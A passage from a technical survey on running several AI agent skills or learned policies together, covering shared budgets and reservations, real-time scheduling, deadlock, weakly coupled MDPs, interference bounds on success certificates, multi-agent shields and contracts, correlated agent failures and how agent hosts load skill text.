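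The third row shows that keeping to a budget isn't enough. A third of 60 is 20, less than the estimate of 31, so no agent could start, even though the budget would have covered two calls.

The even splits use a type that Khan wrote in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget of this type, or that uses the original again after splitting it or handing it to another agent. This resembles ownership in separation logic, with the compiler doing the checking. A lock works just as well if the programmer remembers to use it. The compiler doesn't check the estimate of how much of the budget a call will use, and the protection covers only a single process, so agents on several machines still need a common quota service.

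Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest unintended spend a user reported was about $2,150. Khan looked for projects with such problems, so the collection can't show how common they are. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. Of these 110, Khan assigned 11 to delegation among several agents and 27 to retry loops, which can happen with a single agent. A second rater agreed only moderately with the groupings.

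Many existing safeguards limit the wrong quantity or act too late. Khan tested five of them on a retry loop with a cap of 2 cents, and all five overspent in each of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps rather than the cost, which can vary greatly from step to step. The other two checked the cost only after each call had returned, which lets through the call that breaks the cap. When several agents call at once, such a check can let through one of these calls from each agent.

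### Returning what is unused, and charges that arrive late

So far each skill has known its need in advance. If A and B must reserve before they know how much they need, each has to reserve 70, so only one can run at a time. If A goes first, uses only 20 and returns 50, the pool has 80 and B can start. If A uses all 70, the remaining 30 won't cover B's reservation, even if B would have needed only 20. With reservations, both skills get served in half the cases instead of three quarters, and B always has to wait for A.

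In Khan's locked test, the first agent's refund left 37 in the pool, so a second agent could have made its call if it had waited and retried. Reservations are based on estimates, and Khan's default estimator reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost. The median was 2.5 times, so a minority of calls had very high estimates. Counting the tokens with a tokenizer before each call brought the ratio of reserved to actual cost close to 1, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. With either method, a reservation based on the caller's output limit may be too small for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit doesn't cover.

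A program also needs a rule for how much of a reservation to give back. *Agent libOS* returns all of it only if it can establish that the operation never started. If the operation ran, it charges the measured use. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, for example because the connection dropped after the request went out, it charges the full reserved amount. If its own accounting fails after a call has had an effect, it doesn't undo the call, and the reservation stays on record until a recovery step deals with it.

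Payments are harder because a merchant may charge a card days after the skill has finished. The payment ledger of Ciliberto and colleagues handles this by recording a limit before the Airlock asks the provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use virtual card. If the request times out, the Airlock retries with the same identifier so that the provider doesn't issue a second instruction. The Airlock never lowers or removes a ledger entry. The amount charged on each instruction is at most the limit issued, which is at most the limit in the ledger. Summed over all instructions, the charges therefore stay within the budget, even if some arrive after the contract has closed, provided nobody can issue new instructions and the provider keeps respecting the limits. Database designers have used the same principle since Patrick O'Neil published the escrow method in 1986.

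The drawback is that money can stay reserved permanently. If a hotel has a limit of 70 and charges 55, the Airlock keeps the remaining 15 reserved because the hotel might charge again. Khan's program returns the difference, but it relies on the provider's report of what the call cost, and Khan notes that this report may be missing if a response is cancelled partway. Some payment providers also let merchants exceed a limit slightly, in which case the ledger has to record the limit plus the tolerance.

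### Processor time

Skills that share a budget of money only have to keep their total spending within it. When they share a processor, each skill also needs its time before its deadline, and it fails if its full share comes too late.

Suppose skill A keeps a robot balanced and needs 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 5. Skill B analyses camera images and needs 4 in every 7. Each must finish its work before its next period begins. Running alone, A finishes after 2 milliseconds and B after 4, so each meets its deadline. Together they need 2/5 + 4/7 = 34/35 of the processor's time, slightly less than its full capacity.

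Now let both start at time 0 and give A priority, so that A interrupts B whenever it has work to do:

| Time | Running | State of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A | Waiting |
| 2 to 5 | B | 3 of its 4 milliseconds done |
| 5 to 7 | A | Waiting, and past its deadline from 7 |
| 7 to 8 | B | Finished at 8 |

B misses its deadline by 1 millisecond. Response-time analysis finds this without drawing the timeline. Write C for the longest time a skill can run in each period, T for the length of its period, and R for the worst delay between the start of a period and the end of the skill's work. For skill i, the calculation starts from R⁽⁰⁾ = Cᵢ and repeats this step until the value stops changing:

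R⁽ᵏ⁾ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈R⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

The sum runs over the skills with higher priority, and the brackets round up to a whole number, which is how many times skill j can start before skill i finishes. For B, the first value is 4. The next is 4 + ⌈4/5⌉ × 2 = 6. A can start a second time within 6, so the next value is 4 + ⌈6/5⌉ × 2 = 8. Another step gives 8 again, so B's worst response time is 8, which misses its deadline of 7. Buttazzo (2005), in *Rate Monotonic vs. EDF*, credits exact tests of this kind to three groups, including Joseph and Pandya in 1986.

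Giving B priority doesn't help, because A then waits for B and finishes at 6, after its deadline of 5. But the processor can meet every deadline if it always runs the skill whose deadline comes first, a rule called earliest deadline first. At time 5, B's deadline is 7 and A's next one is 10, so B carries on and finishes at 6. Under this rule, independent periodic tasks with deadlines at the ends of their periods meet every deadline exactly when their shares sum to at most 1. When priorities are fixed and tasks with shorter periods rank higher, Buttazzo gives a safe total of n × (2^(1/n) − 1) for n tasks, which is about 0.83 for two tasks and falls towards 0.69 as n grows. Some sets above that total still meet every deadline, and the recurrence shows which ones.

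To use the recurrence, B's author needs to know only A's longest run and period. A's guarantee condition is that it uses at most 2 milliseconds in every 5. Adding a skill requires a fresh calculation only for skills with lower priority, so A's and B's results still hold if the new skill ranks below both. The analysis also helps with the time limit in the certificates of Neary and colleagues, because it bounds the delay from other skills, which would otherwise be a guess.

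The bound depends on strong assumptions. Each skill's longest running time must be known, the processor must be able to interrupt a lower-priority skill, and no skill may wait for something another holds. A small control network that does the same arithmetic each time nearly meets the first assumption. An agent that waits for a language model has no known longest running time, so the method suits robot routines better than agents. If B runs longer than its author stated, the fixed priorities still protect A, but an overrun by A delays B.

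### When each skill holds what the other needs

Reservations can also cause deadlock, as the locks on the account and the order form did earlier. On a laboratory robot, for example, skill A may hold the arm and wait for the weighing scale while skill B holds the scale and waits for the arm.

Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) set out four conditions for deadlock in *System Deadlocks*:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one skill at a time can use the resource.
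- **Hold and wait:** a skill keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a resource away from its holder.
- **Circular wait:** each skill in a circle waits for something that the next one holds.

The robot skills meet all four conditions. Removing any one prevents deadlock, but mutual exclusion usually can't be removed, because two skills can't move one arm to different places at the same time. A robot could take the arm away from A, but A might be holding a full beaker. Hold and wait can be removed by having every skill request everything it needs at once. The UC Davis course handout *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* points out that making a skill release what it holds when it asks for more also works.

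The most common remedy for deadlock prevents skills from waiting for each other in a circle. Designers number the resources, for example the arm as 1 and the scale as 2, and require every skill to take them in ascending order. A circle then can't form, because each skill in it would be waiting for a resource with a higher number than any it held, and the numbers can't keep rising all the way round and return to the start. A skill that weighs a sample before moving it still has to take the arm first, so the arm may stand idle for a while. The rule is also difficult for an agent that finds out what it needs as it goes. If it holds resource 7 and discovers that it needs resource 3, it has to release resource 7 and start again.

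Acquiring resources in a fixed order doesn't prevent deadlock when skills draw units from a single pool. Suppose A and B each need 70 from a budget of 100 and reserve 40 first, then 30. Once both have reserved 40, only 20 is left and neither can reserve the rest, although the budget was enough for one of them. Requesting all 70 at once solves this, because one skill gets the full amount and the other gets a refusal it can act on.

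The banker's algorithm is a more flexible remedy. Each skill declares its maximum need in advance, and the allocator grants a request only if every skill could still finish in some order. The algorithm assumes that skills give back what they used when they finish, which is true of memory or tools but not of money or battery charge. According to the University of Virginia course page on the subject, it is doubtful that any modern software uses the algorithm. The page also describes fixed rules as far more common, and notes that operating systems that can't depend on them usually detect the deadlock, stop a program and restart it.

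### Planning with a shared limit

Reservation gives a resource to the first skill that requests it, even if another would benefit more. A planner can allocate resources better given how each task is likely to develop and the value of each outcome. The usual model for one task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the transition function described earlier and a reward for each step.

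In a weakly coupled Markov decision process, a planner controls N such tasks at once. Each has its own state, and no task's action changes another's state. The tasks are connected only by a limit on what their actions cost, which must hold at every step:

c₁(s₁, a₁) + … + c_N(s_N, a_N) ≤ b

Here cₙ(sₙ, aₙ) is the amount of the resource that task n uses when it takes action aₙ in state sₙ. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) calls such limits linking or budget constraints and allows several at once. The tasks would satisfy Bernstein's conditions if they didn't share the resource, so sharing it is the only source of interference in the model.

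If the planner treats all tasks as one decision process, the state of that process must list the state of every task, so ten tasks with ten states each already give ten billion combinations. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) reports that exact methods for planning under a joint budget work for only a few dozen agents.

The usual way to avoid planning all the tasks jointly is to require the resource limit to hold only on average over time. The planner can then solve each task separately, maximising its reward minus a penalty for each unit of the resource it uses. With a penalty of 1 per unit, a job with a reward of 30 that uses 20 units is worth running, but a job with a reward of 50 that uses 70 units isn't. The planner raises the penalty if average use exceeds the limit and lowers it if average use falls below it. Any plan that keeps to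 the limit at every step also keeps to it on average, so the best reward under the average limit is at least as high as the best under the strict one. The planner can use this upper bound to judge a strict plan without finding the best strict plan.

The relaxed plan can break the real limit. In the 20-or-70 example, each skill needs 45 on average, so always serving both uses 90 and satisfies an average limit of 100. But one time in four, the two skills need 140 together. This is acceptable if they can make up for overuse in one period by using less in another, but not if the limit applies in every period. The standard version of a related model, the constrained Markov decision process, bounds the expected cumulative cost. An expected cost of 90 could mean a cost of 0 nine times out of ten and 900 the tenth time, so such a bound can't guarantee a firm cap.

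The planner has to turn average shares into actual choices that keep the strict limit. Suppose one machine serves three tasks, and the relaxed plan runs each with probability 1/3. If each task drew its own random number, two or more would start at once in 7 cases out of 27. The planner can avoid this by making a single draw that picks one of the three. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) mentions this kind of random rounding as an added difficulty when tasks have more complicated costs.

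The loss from such repairs shrinks as the number of tasks grows, because chance variations partly cancel out. If 100 robots each need to charge with probability ½, an average of 50 do, with a typical variation of 5, or 10%. For 10,000 robots, the typical variation is 50 out of 5,000, or 1%. *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026) proves that, for N tasks of the same kind with several actions and several limits, the shortfall from the best achievable reward can shrink in proportion to 1/N. Earlier results for this class showed only that the shortfall goes to zero. These results are useful for a large fleet but guarantee little for two skills, though a planner can often solve a problem that small exactly.

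Unlike a per-step limit, a battery or project budget doesn't renew at each step. In *Solving Truly Massive Budgeted Monotonic POMDPs with Oracle-Guided Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024), otherwise independent components share one total budget, so anything the planner gives one leaves less for the rest. The planner therefore has to consider the remaining budget in every decision, because a choice that seems to use little now can leave a task without resources later.

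Planners of this kind also need every task to have an action that uses no resources. In the simplest weakly coupled problems, known as restless bandits, each task can be active or passive, and a passive task uses none of the shared resource. A robot routine that is carrying a hot pan can't always wait, and neither can a half-finished payment that will expire. The author of such a skill has to certify what it does when it gets no resources, or reserve enough in advance for it to reach a point where it can safely stop.

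## Learned policies: when another skill changes the environment a policy was trained in

Planning models for shared budgets assume that no task's action changes another task's state. Two learned skills running in the same room usually violate that assumption, and each then changes the transition function that the other's certificate depends on.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formula for the change. Let P(s, (a, b), s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when skill A takes action a and skill B takes action b. If B follows a policy π, which takes action b in state s with probability π(s, b), then A faces this transition function:

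P_B(s, a, s′) = Σ_b π(s, b) × P(s, (a, b), s′)

The sum averages over what B might do. A's certificate normally comes from this formula with B always doing nothing, but A then has to run while B follows its real policy.

### How far a success probability can move

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If a robot's forward move succeeds with probability 0.9 when A runs alone and 0.89 when B is also running, and otherwise slips, the distance is 0.01. The symbol δ denotes the largest such distance over every state A can meet and every action it can take there.

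To see what δ does to a whole run, imagine running A twice in parallel from the same start, once alone and once with B:

1. The two next-state distributions have at least 1 − δ of their probability in common. We can therefore draw both next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. While the two runs are in the same state, A's policy can make the same random choice in both, so the first step of the argument applies again.
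3. After T steps, the runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − δ)^T.
4. Identical runs have identical outcomes, so the two success probabilities can differ only because of the remaining runs.

This gives a bound for any outcome that the first T steps decide:

|Pr(outcome with B) − Pr(outcome alone)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^T

For a certificate of 0.95 and a time limit of 100 steps, the consequences are severe:

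| Largest shift per step, δ | Possible change over 100 steps | What remains of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.855 |
| 0.01 | 0.634 | 0.316 |
| 0.03 | 0.952 | 0 |

The last column is a lower bound, and the real success rate may be much higher, because A's policy may recover from a nudge and B might clear a path for it. But the bound isn't unrealistically low. If B has a 1% chance of ending A's run at each step, and the route takes all 100 steps, A succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.366, or about 0.35.

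The exponent counts only the steps at which B can change something. If B passes through the room and can affect at most 5 of the 100 steps, a δ of 0.01 leaves a floor of 0.901. Keeping skills apart for most of a run can therefore raise the certified floor as much as reducing δ.

### What it takes to know δ

Where B writes nothing that A's next state depends on, δ is zero, and a footprint can establish this without any trials. Elsewhere, estimating δ requires a model of the two skills acting together or a great many measurements. Being 95% sure that one event in one state has a probability below 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials in which it never happens. Measuring A's success rate directly with B running needs far fewer trials. A thousand runs from one entry state give a rate near 0.95 to within about 1.4 percentage points.

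The bound is more useful when B doesn't exist yet or comes from someone else. A's author can then state δ as a numerical rely condition, "nothing else shifts A's next state by more than 0.001", and publish the floor of 0.855 with it. B's author has to show that B stays within that limit.

A's state description may also omit B's position and activity. The next state then depends on information missing from A's model, so no single transition function describes A's environment, and δ has to hold for every state B might be in. According to *Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (2011), starting or stopping a concurrent sub-plan may in general require changes to the state and action space of the decision process. If B is still learning, its policy also changes, so an earlier measurement of δ may no longer be valid. The bound also doesn't help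 if B blocks the doorway before A starts, because A may then begin outside the entry states that its certificate covers.

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, avoid the problem by running one subtask at a time. They assume that every agent has an idle policy that doesn't disturb the working agents. Each contract sets a time limit and a required success probability for a subtask, and they define that probability with every other agent idle. In their main example, a knight, a king and a rook cross a maze whose gates open only while pieces stand on pressure plates. An idle knight can still help the king by staying on its plate to keep a gate open.

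In three benchmark tasks, with five training runs each, the teams completed every final evaluation. Some took longer than teams trained by other methods, as expected, because they work in turns. Klukas and Neary warn that their measured success rates are not certified worst-case rates, and they leave concurrent subtasks to future work.

### Two skills that drive one body

When A and B command the same wheels, a rule must combine their commands into one. Suppose that at each step the rule follows B's command with probability w and A's otherwise. The distribution of the next state then differs from the one A expects by at most w, so w replaces δ in the bound. The lower bound from A's 0.95 certificate falls to 0.316 over 100 steps if w is 0.01, and reaches zero within five steps if w is 0.5.

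Averaging the commands can be worse. If A steers left around a pillar and B steers right, the average drives the robot straight into it. Strict alternation can also fail because B can undo each of A's moves, as when one routine sends the robot to its charger and another sends it to the door. In each case, the robot follows a new policy that nobody trained or tested.

A designer can instead have one skill control the wheels and another the arm. The skills then no longer compete over commands, but one may still affect the other. For example, reaching out with a heavy box shifts the robot's weight, so the wheels respond differently and δ for the driving skill is no longer zero.

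### Options that run side by side

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2013; first presented in 2001) defines this kind of division precisely for options. Each option has a set of state variables that it controls, and two options may run together only if their sets don't overlap. In the paper's factory example, delivering a part and loading a part both control the robot's position, so they can't run together. An inventory process controls only whether a part is ready, so it can run alongside either one. With options sorted into classes this way, a planner can build a joint action by taking at most one option from each class.

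When the sets of variables are disjoint and the chance events in a step are independent, the one-step probabilities multiply. Disjoint variables alone don't ensure that independence. If both conditions hold, and the robot reaches the next cell with probability 0.9 and a part becomes ready with probability 0.2, both happen in the same step with probability 0.18. The planner can then build a model of the joint action from the separate models, with no further training.

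The model doesn't restrict reads, and neither does the rule that agents write to separate files. The inventory process can therefore change whether a part is ready while the robot is on its way to load it. The product formula gives a planner the correct new probabilities, but loading may not keep the success rate it had when no other process was changing the part.

#### When does a joint skill end?

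Options started together seldom finish together, so the agent needs a rule for when to make its next decision. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan's later paper, *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions*, compares three such rules. Each can invalidate the separate skills' certificates in a different way.

| Rule | Next decision | Skills still running | Risk to the separate certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | When one skill ends | They stop | A stopped skill may not have reached its postcondition |
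| All | When every skill has ended | None | An early result may be lost before the last skill ends |
| Continue | When one skill ends | They carry on, and new ones may start beside them | The neighbours change in the middle of a run |

They proved that the best policy under "any" is at least as good as the best under "continue", which is at least as good as the best under "all", which is at least as good as the best policy that runs one skill at a time. "Any" does at least as well as "continue" because an agent under "any" can restart whatever was running, so it has every choice that "continue" offers and more. Restarting is safe when an option's behaviour depends only on the present state, since it is then the same as carrying on, but a skill with an internal timer would lose its progress.

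The rules were tested in a small simulated building where each door has two locks and the agent must hold both keys at once. Each key takes a different time to fetch, and the agent drops a held key 30% of the time. The agent could run one navigation action at the same time as one action for each key, and about ten of the more than a hundred combinations were permitted. All three concurrent rules produced faster routes than taking one action at a time. The "any" rule gave the fastest routes, and the "continue" rule was nearly as fast and took less training.

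The keys also show why the rule matters for certificates. "The agent holds key 1" is true when the first fetching skill ends, but it isn't stable: if the second key arrives four steps later, the agent still holds the first with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. A good joint policy starts the slower fetch earlier, which neither fetching skill could learn alone.

#### Using the slack in a skill

Skills that control overlapping parts of the body may still be able to run together if one of them is flexible. In many states, a learned skill has several actions that are almost equally good. *Coarticulation* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2005) uses this flexibility by ranking the agent's skills and using a lower-ranked skill to choose among the actions that are acceptable for the higher-ranked one.

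Letting the lower-ranked skill choose among the actions acceptable to the higher-ranked skill can reduce the higher-ranked skill's chance of success. If no single choice lowers that chance by more than ε, T choices lower it by at most T × ε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a skill certified to succeed with probability at least 0.95 still succeeds with probability at least 0.85. The lower-ranked skill has no such guarantee, because the acceptable actions may never include one that it needs.

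### Parallel nodes in behaviour trees

Robot engineers and game developers often arrange skills in a behaviour tree. The root sends a signal called a tick down the tree many times a second, and each skill that receives it does a little work and returns "success", "failure" or "running". A parallel node ticks all its N children. In the usual definition, it succeeds when M of them return success, and fails when too many have failed for M to succeed. Setting M = 1 gives the "any" rule above, and M = N gives "all".

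In the basic version, M children must succeed on the same tick, so the node rechecks early results before it finishes. If the first child reports "key held" and the key then falls, the node goes back to running. Some software packages instead record a child's success and stop ticking it. This saves work, but the node can report success after the key has fallen.

An ordinary parallel node in a behaviour tree has no information about which resources its children use. If two children both command the wheels, both will do so on every tick unless the designer prevents it by hand. In a 2021 paper on concurrency in behaviour trees, Michele Colledanchise and Lorenzo Natale observed that, for this reason, designers rarely use parallel composition except with simple behaviours. They added nodes that use information declared by the skills. One kind ticks a child only if the resources it declares are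 free. Another compares the children's progress and holds back the one that is ahead, for instance so that two arms lift a tray together.

Like locks, such declarations prevent two skills from using the same actuator at once, but they don't show that either skill still achieves its certified success rate. A child skill that waits for the arm may miss its time limit, and one that has sole use of the arm can still encounter objects that the other skill has moved.

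### Shields and the joint actions they lose

For safety, engineers can replace a success rate with a rule about permitted actions. A shield is a filter that lets a policy choose only among actions that can't lead to an unsafe state, now or later. Software computes it from a model of the environment:

1. Start with all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead outside the set that is left.
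3. Repeat until the set stops shrinking.

In the remaining states, the shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the system inside the set. The system therefore stays safe even if the policy is untrained or badly trained, provided the system starts in one of these states.

This calculation depends on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are. A second skill that only makes slips more frequent can therefore invalidate a success certificate without making the shield unsafe. But if the second skill can lead to a next state that the model left out, for example by rolling a trolley into the robot's path, the shield may permit an unsafe action.

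A single shield for several agents needs the state of every agent, and the work of computing it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing one for a line of three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% done. Separate shields take much less computation and require no communication while the agents run, but they can rule out safe and useful combinations of actions.

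*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the loss with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. Here, 1 could mean driving into a narrow doorway and 0 could mean waiting.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | Safe | Safe |
| Agent 1 enters | Safe, and best for the team | Collision |

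A central shield permits all three safe pairs of actions. A separate shield for agent 1 has to be safe against anything agent 2 might do, so it never lets agent 1 enter. Agent 2's shield keeps agent 2 out for the same reason, so both agents wait forever.

Any action that one shield allows may coincide with any action that the other allows, so the pairs that separate shields permit form a rectangle in the table. The three safe cells don't form a rectangle, so separate shields can safely permit at most two of them. One of these two-cell rectangles contains the best pair of actions, but the agents can use it only if they know that agent 2 will wait.

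### Certifying promises that depend on each other

Adalat and colleagues supply such knowledge with a contract that contains one promise per agent. They write the promises in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. In the doorway, agent 2 could promise always to wait, or to wait until agent 1 is through. In this logic, the second promise means "until, or forever if that never happens", so agent 1 may delay indefinitely and agent 2 may never move. Like the step-by-step argument behind mutual guarantee conditions, the method covers safety but not progress.

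The promises must together imply the safety rule for the whole team. Software then turns each promise into a small monitor with "bad" states, which it enters as soon as the promise is beyond saving. The main check works on combinations of an environment state and a state of each monitor:

1. Start with all combinations.
2. Keep a combination only if no promise is broken in it and there is a non-empty rectangle of actions whose every possible result is still in the set.
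3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

If the starting combination survives, the contract is certified, and each agent's shield is its side of the rectangle. The shields then need no communication during the run, as long as each agent can determine its permitted actions from what it has observed.

Mutual reliance is sound because the check tests all the promises at once. The run starts inside the surviving set, and every permitted joint action keeps it there, so no agent can be the first to break its promise. If the promises were checked separately, agent 1 might rely on a promise that agent 2 can keep only if agent 1 does something it never agreed to.

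#### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues use a program to generate many candidate contracts and keep the certified ones. During training, the team tries different certified contracts in blocks of episodes and gradually favours those that bring the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so a single proof covers each episode.

| Environment | What the shields must prevent | Ordinary separate shields for this rule | Contracts certified |
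|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland (trains) | Deadlock on a single track | Exist | 337 of 4,097 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Failed attempts to pick up food | Exist | 390 of 4,097 |
| Car Platoon | A gap that closes or grows too wide | Exist | 22 of 12,001 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | Blocking a robot that carries a requested shelf | Do not exist | 16 of 1,369 |
| Connector (grid routing) | Blocking another agent's reserved route | Do not exist | 81 of 4,097 |
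| Pressure Plate | Cutting off a runner's way back | Do not exist | 1 of 2 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. A separate shield must assume that a holder could step off at any moment, so it never lets the runner enter a doorway. The certified contract commits the holders to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can cross.

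Where ordinary separate shields exist, the contracts brought higher rewards than those shields did, closer to the rewards of a shielded central controller. Adalat and colleagues report the rewards only as learning curves averaged over three runs, without a table of final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The environments were also small, with two or three learning agents. Selecting contracts added little to training time, not counting the time spent building the contract library. The proof covers only the agents and events in the model, so it does not apply if an unmodelled delivery robot enters the warehouse.

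### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid circular reliance by putting the agents in an order and letting each rely only on guarantees from agents before it. Their main example is a line of cars in which every car except the leader has its own policy and must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. This can't be proved for a car on its own, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car stops and loses control of its gap. It can be proved if the car behind is assumed not to hit it. The rearmost car has no car behind it and needs no assumption, so its proof can come first.

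This method also solves the doorway problem, because agent 2 can promise to wait without relying on anyone, and agent 1 can then rely on that promise. The method fails when no agent can promise first. If two robots carry a table, neither can promise on its own that its end stays level, because the other could tip it. Adalat and colleagues' simultaneous check can certify the pair, since both ends start level and a steady grip on both sides keeps them level. Rewording the promises may also help. Either robot can be the first to promise a steady grip, because that depends only on its own action.

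In both methods, people or a search program must come up with the promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, though the choices were natural in their two case studies. The shields were quick to compute. One took 6.5 seconds, and every car in a line of ten could use a copy of it.

#### Training each policy with the others in place

The promises also let policies be trained under the transition function they will later face. Brorholt and colleagues define an agent as depending on another if the other's choices change the probability of what it observes. If these dependencies contain no cycle, the agents can learn one after another. An agent that depends on no other agent learns first, its policy is then frozen, and the next agent trains with that policy running. They prove that any sequence of observations has the same probability in training as in the finished system, so δ is zero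 for these agents.

Shields help by removing dependencies between cars. Without them, whether a car crashes depends on the cars ahead and behind. If a shield stops the car behind from hitting it, its safety depends only on the cars ahead, so the policies can be trained in order from the front of the line to the back.

In the ten-car line, a policy's score was the sum of the distances between cars over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Cars with random policies behind shields scored 71,871, and a single shielded policy that controlled all the cars did only slightly better. Learning in sequence brought the score down to 26,435. The best result from a standard multi-agent method without shields was lower, at 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, learning in sequence did better than both alternatives,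 scoring 172 against 292 for the central policy and 291 for the unshielded method. The sequential policies aren't the best possible for the team, because each agent minimises only its own score.

### The chance that both skills succeed

Users usually need both skills to succeed. If each fails with probability at most 0.05, at least one fails with probability at most 0.10, so both succeed with probability at least 0.90. This needs no assumption about independence:

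Pr(A and B both succeed) ≥ p_A + p_B − 1

If the two skills were independent, their joint probability would be 0.9025, only slightly above the cautious bound of 0.90. The bound weakens quickly as skills are added. For twenty skills at 0.95 each, it is zero, whereas independence would give 0.36.

The joint lower bound holds only if each 0.95 was measured while the other skill was active. If the figures come from solo runs, the δ bound has to be applied to them first. With δ = 0.001 for each skill over 100 steps, both figures fall to 0.855 and the joint lower bound falls to 0.71.

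*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact alternative, the chain rule, for safety checks that an agent's plan passes one after another. The chain rule multiplies A's success rate by B's success rate among the runs in which A succeeded. The same formula applies to two skills that run at the same time, but measuring the second rate again requires running them together. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extension to several agents as an open problem.

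#### Do agents fail independently?

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the practice of multiplying success rates. Their main experiment had 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent handed work to another. Fixed rules, not a model, scored the results. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the link between their failures. Choosing that model from another vendor made no significant further difference.

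Whether this is good or bad depends on the job. Suppose each agent fails in 10% of missions and the overlap is 90%. Both then fail in about 9.5% of missions, where independence would predict 1%. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer is therefore a poor safety net. But if the job needs both agents to succeed, the overlap helps, because both succeed in about 89% of missions instead of 81%. (The 90% figure shouldn't be compared between systems with different failure rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that measures of this kind can then rank them the wrong way round.)

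They also propose a middle way between assuming that stages succeed independently and assuming nothing about how their successes are related. A program takes measured rates, such as how often particular stages succeed together, allows a margin for sampling error, and finds the lowest joint success rate consistent with them. On data from a four-stage pipeline, using 14 measured quantities instead of 10 raised this lower bound from 0.25 to 0.41. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence gave a less trustworthy answer, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

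Their main experiment passed work from one agent to the next, so it measured shared weaknesses rather than interference between skills running at the same time. An engineer can separate the two effects by running each skill alone and then both together on the same tasks. Suppose skills A and B each succeed in 95% of solo runs. When they run together, A succeeds in 90% of runs, B in 92%, and both in 88%. The drops of 5 and 3 points are due to interference. If failures in the joint runs were independent, both skills would succeed in only 83% of them, so the skills tend to fail in the same runs. The 88% is still below the 90% floor calculated from the solo certificates.

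## Agent skills that share one model's instructions and working environment

When two skills are active in one agent session, a single language model reads both sets of instructions and chooses every action. The skills therefore share the model's context even if they never open the same file. They usually also share a computer and its installed software.

### How a skill's text reaches the model

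The host, the program that runs the agent, loads a package in stages. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured these stages for their library of 163 skills for research.

| Text | When it enters the context | Size for all 163 skills | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | At the start of the session | 14,246 tokens | 67 tokens per skill |
| Instruction files | When the model picks a skill | 482,506 tokens | 2,857 tokens per skill |
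| Reference documents | When the instructions point to one and the model opens it | 2,480,674 tokens | 2,000 tokens per document |

Staged loading lets a host offer all 163 skills using about 7% of a 200,000-token context. But the model has to choose between similar skills from a few sentences about each, and Yan and colleagues found that Claude Code limits the whole list to 6,000 or 8,000 characters, depending on the model. In their tests with two similar skills, this limit would have cut at least one of the two descriptions from 95.8% of the lists shown to Claude Opus 5, so they raised it. Installing several other skills can therefore keep the model from considering a skill.

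Once the model opens a skill's instruction file, the text normally stays in the context for later steps. If the agent writes a commit message with one skill and then release notes with another, it may apply the commit rules to the notes. It may also run one skill's script while following another's instructions. For example, one spreadsheet skill's instructions might require preserving formulas, while the script the agent runs from another skill saves only the computed values.

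The amount of text in the context can lower performance by itself. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents on 360 tasks with live economic data. The agents succeeded on 28.1% of tasks with no skill and 28.3% with a small set of skills retrieved for each task, but only 11.4% with all 50 skills in the context.

### Two installed skills for the same job

The run described at the start, in which checkpoint-2 displaced checkpoint, comes from a study of 6,368 runs. Yan and colleagues took snapshots of 20,947 public code repositories and worked out which skills Claude Code would load in each. They paired installed skills with others that had similar names and descriptions, producing 822,109 candidate pairs. A language model checked a sample of 3,754 pairs and found that the two skills did the same job in 1,639 of them. From this sample, the researchers estimate that nearly one in four installed skills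 shares a project with another skill that does the same job.

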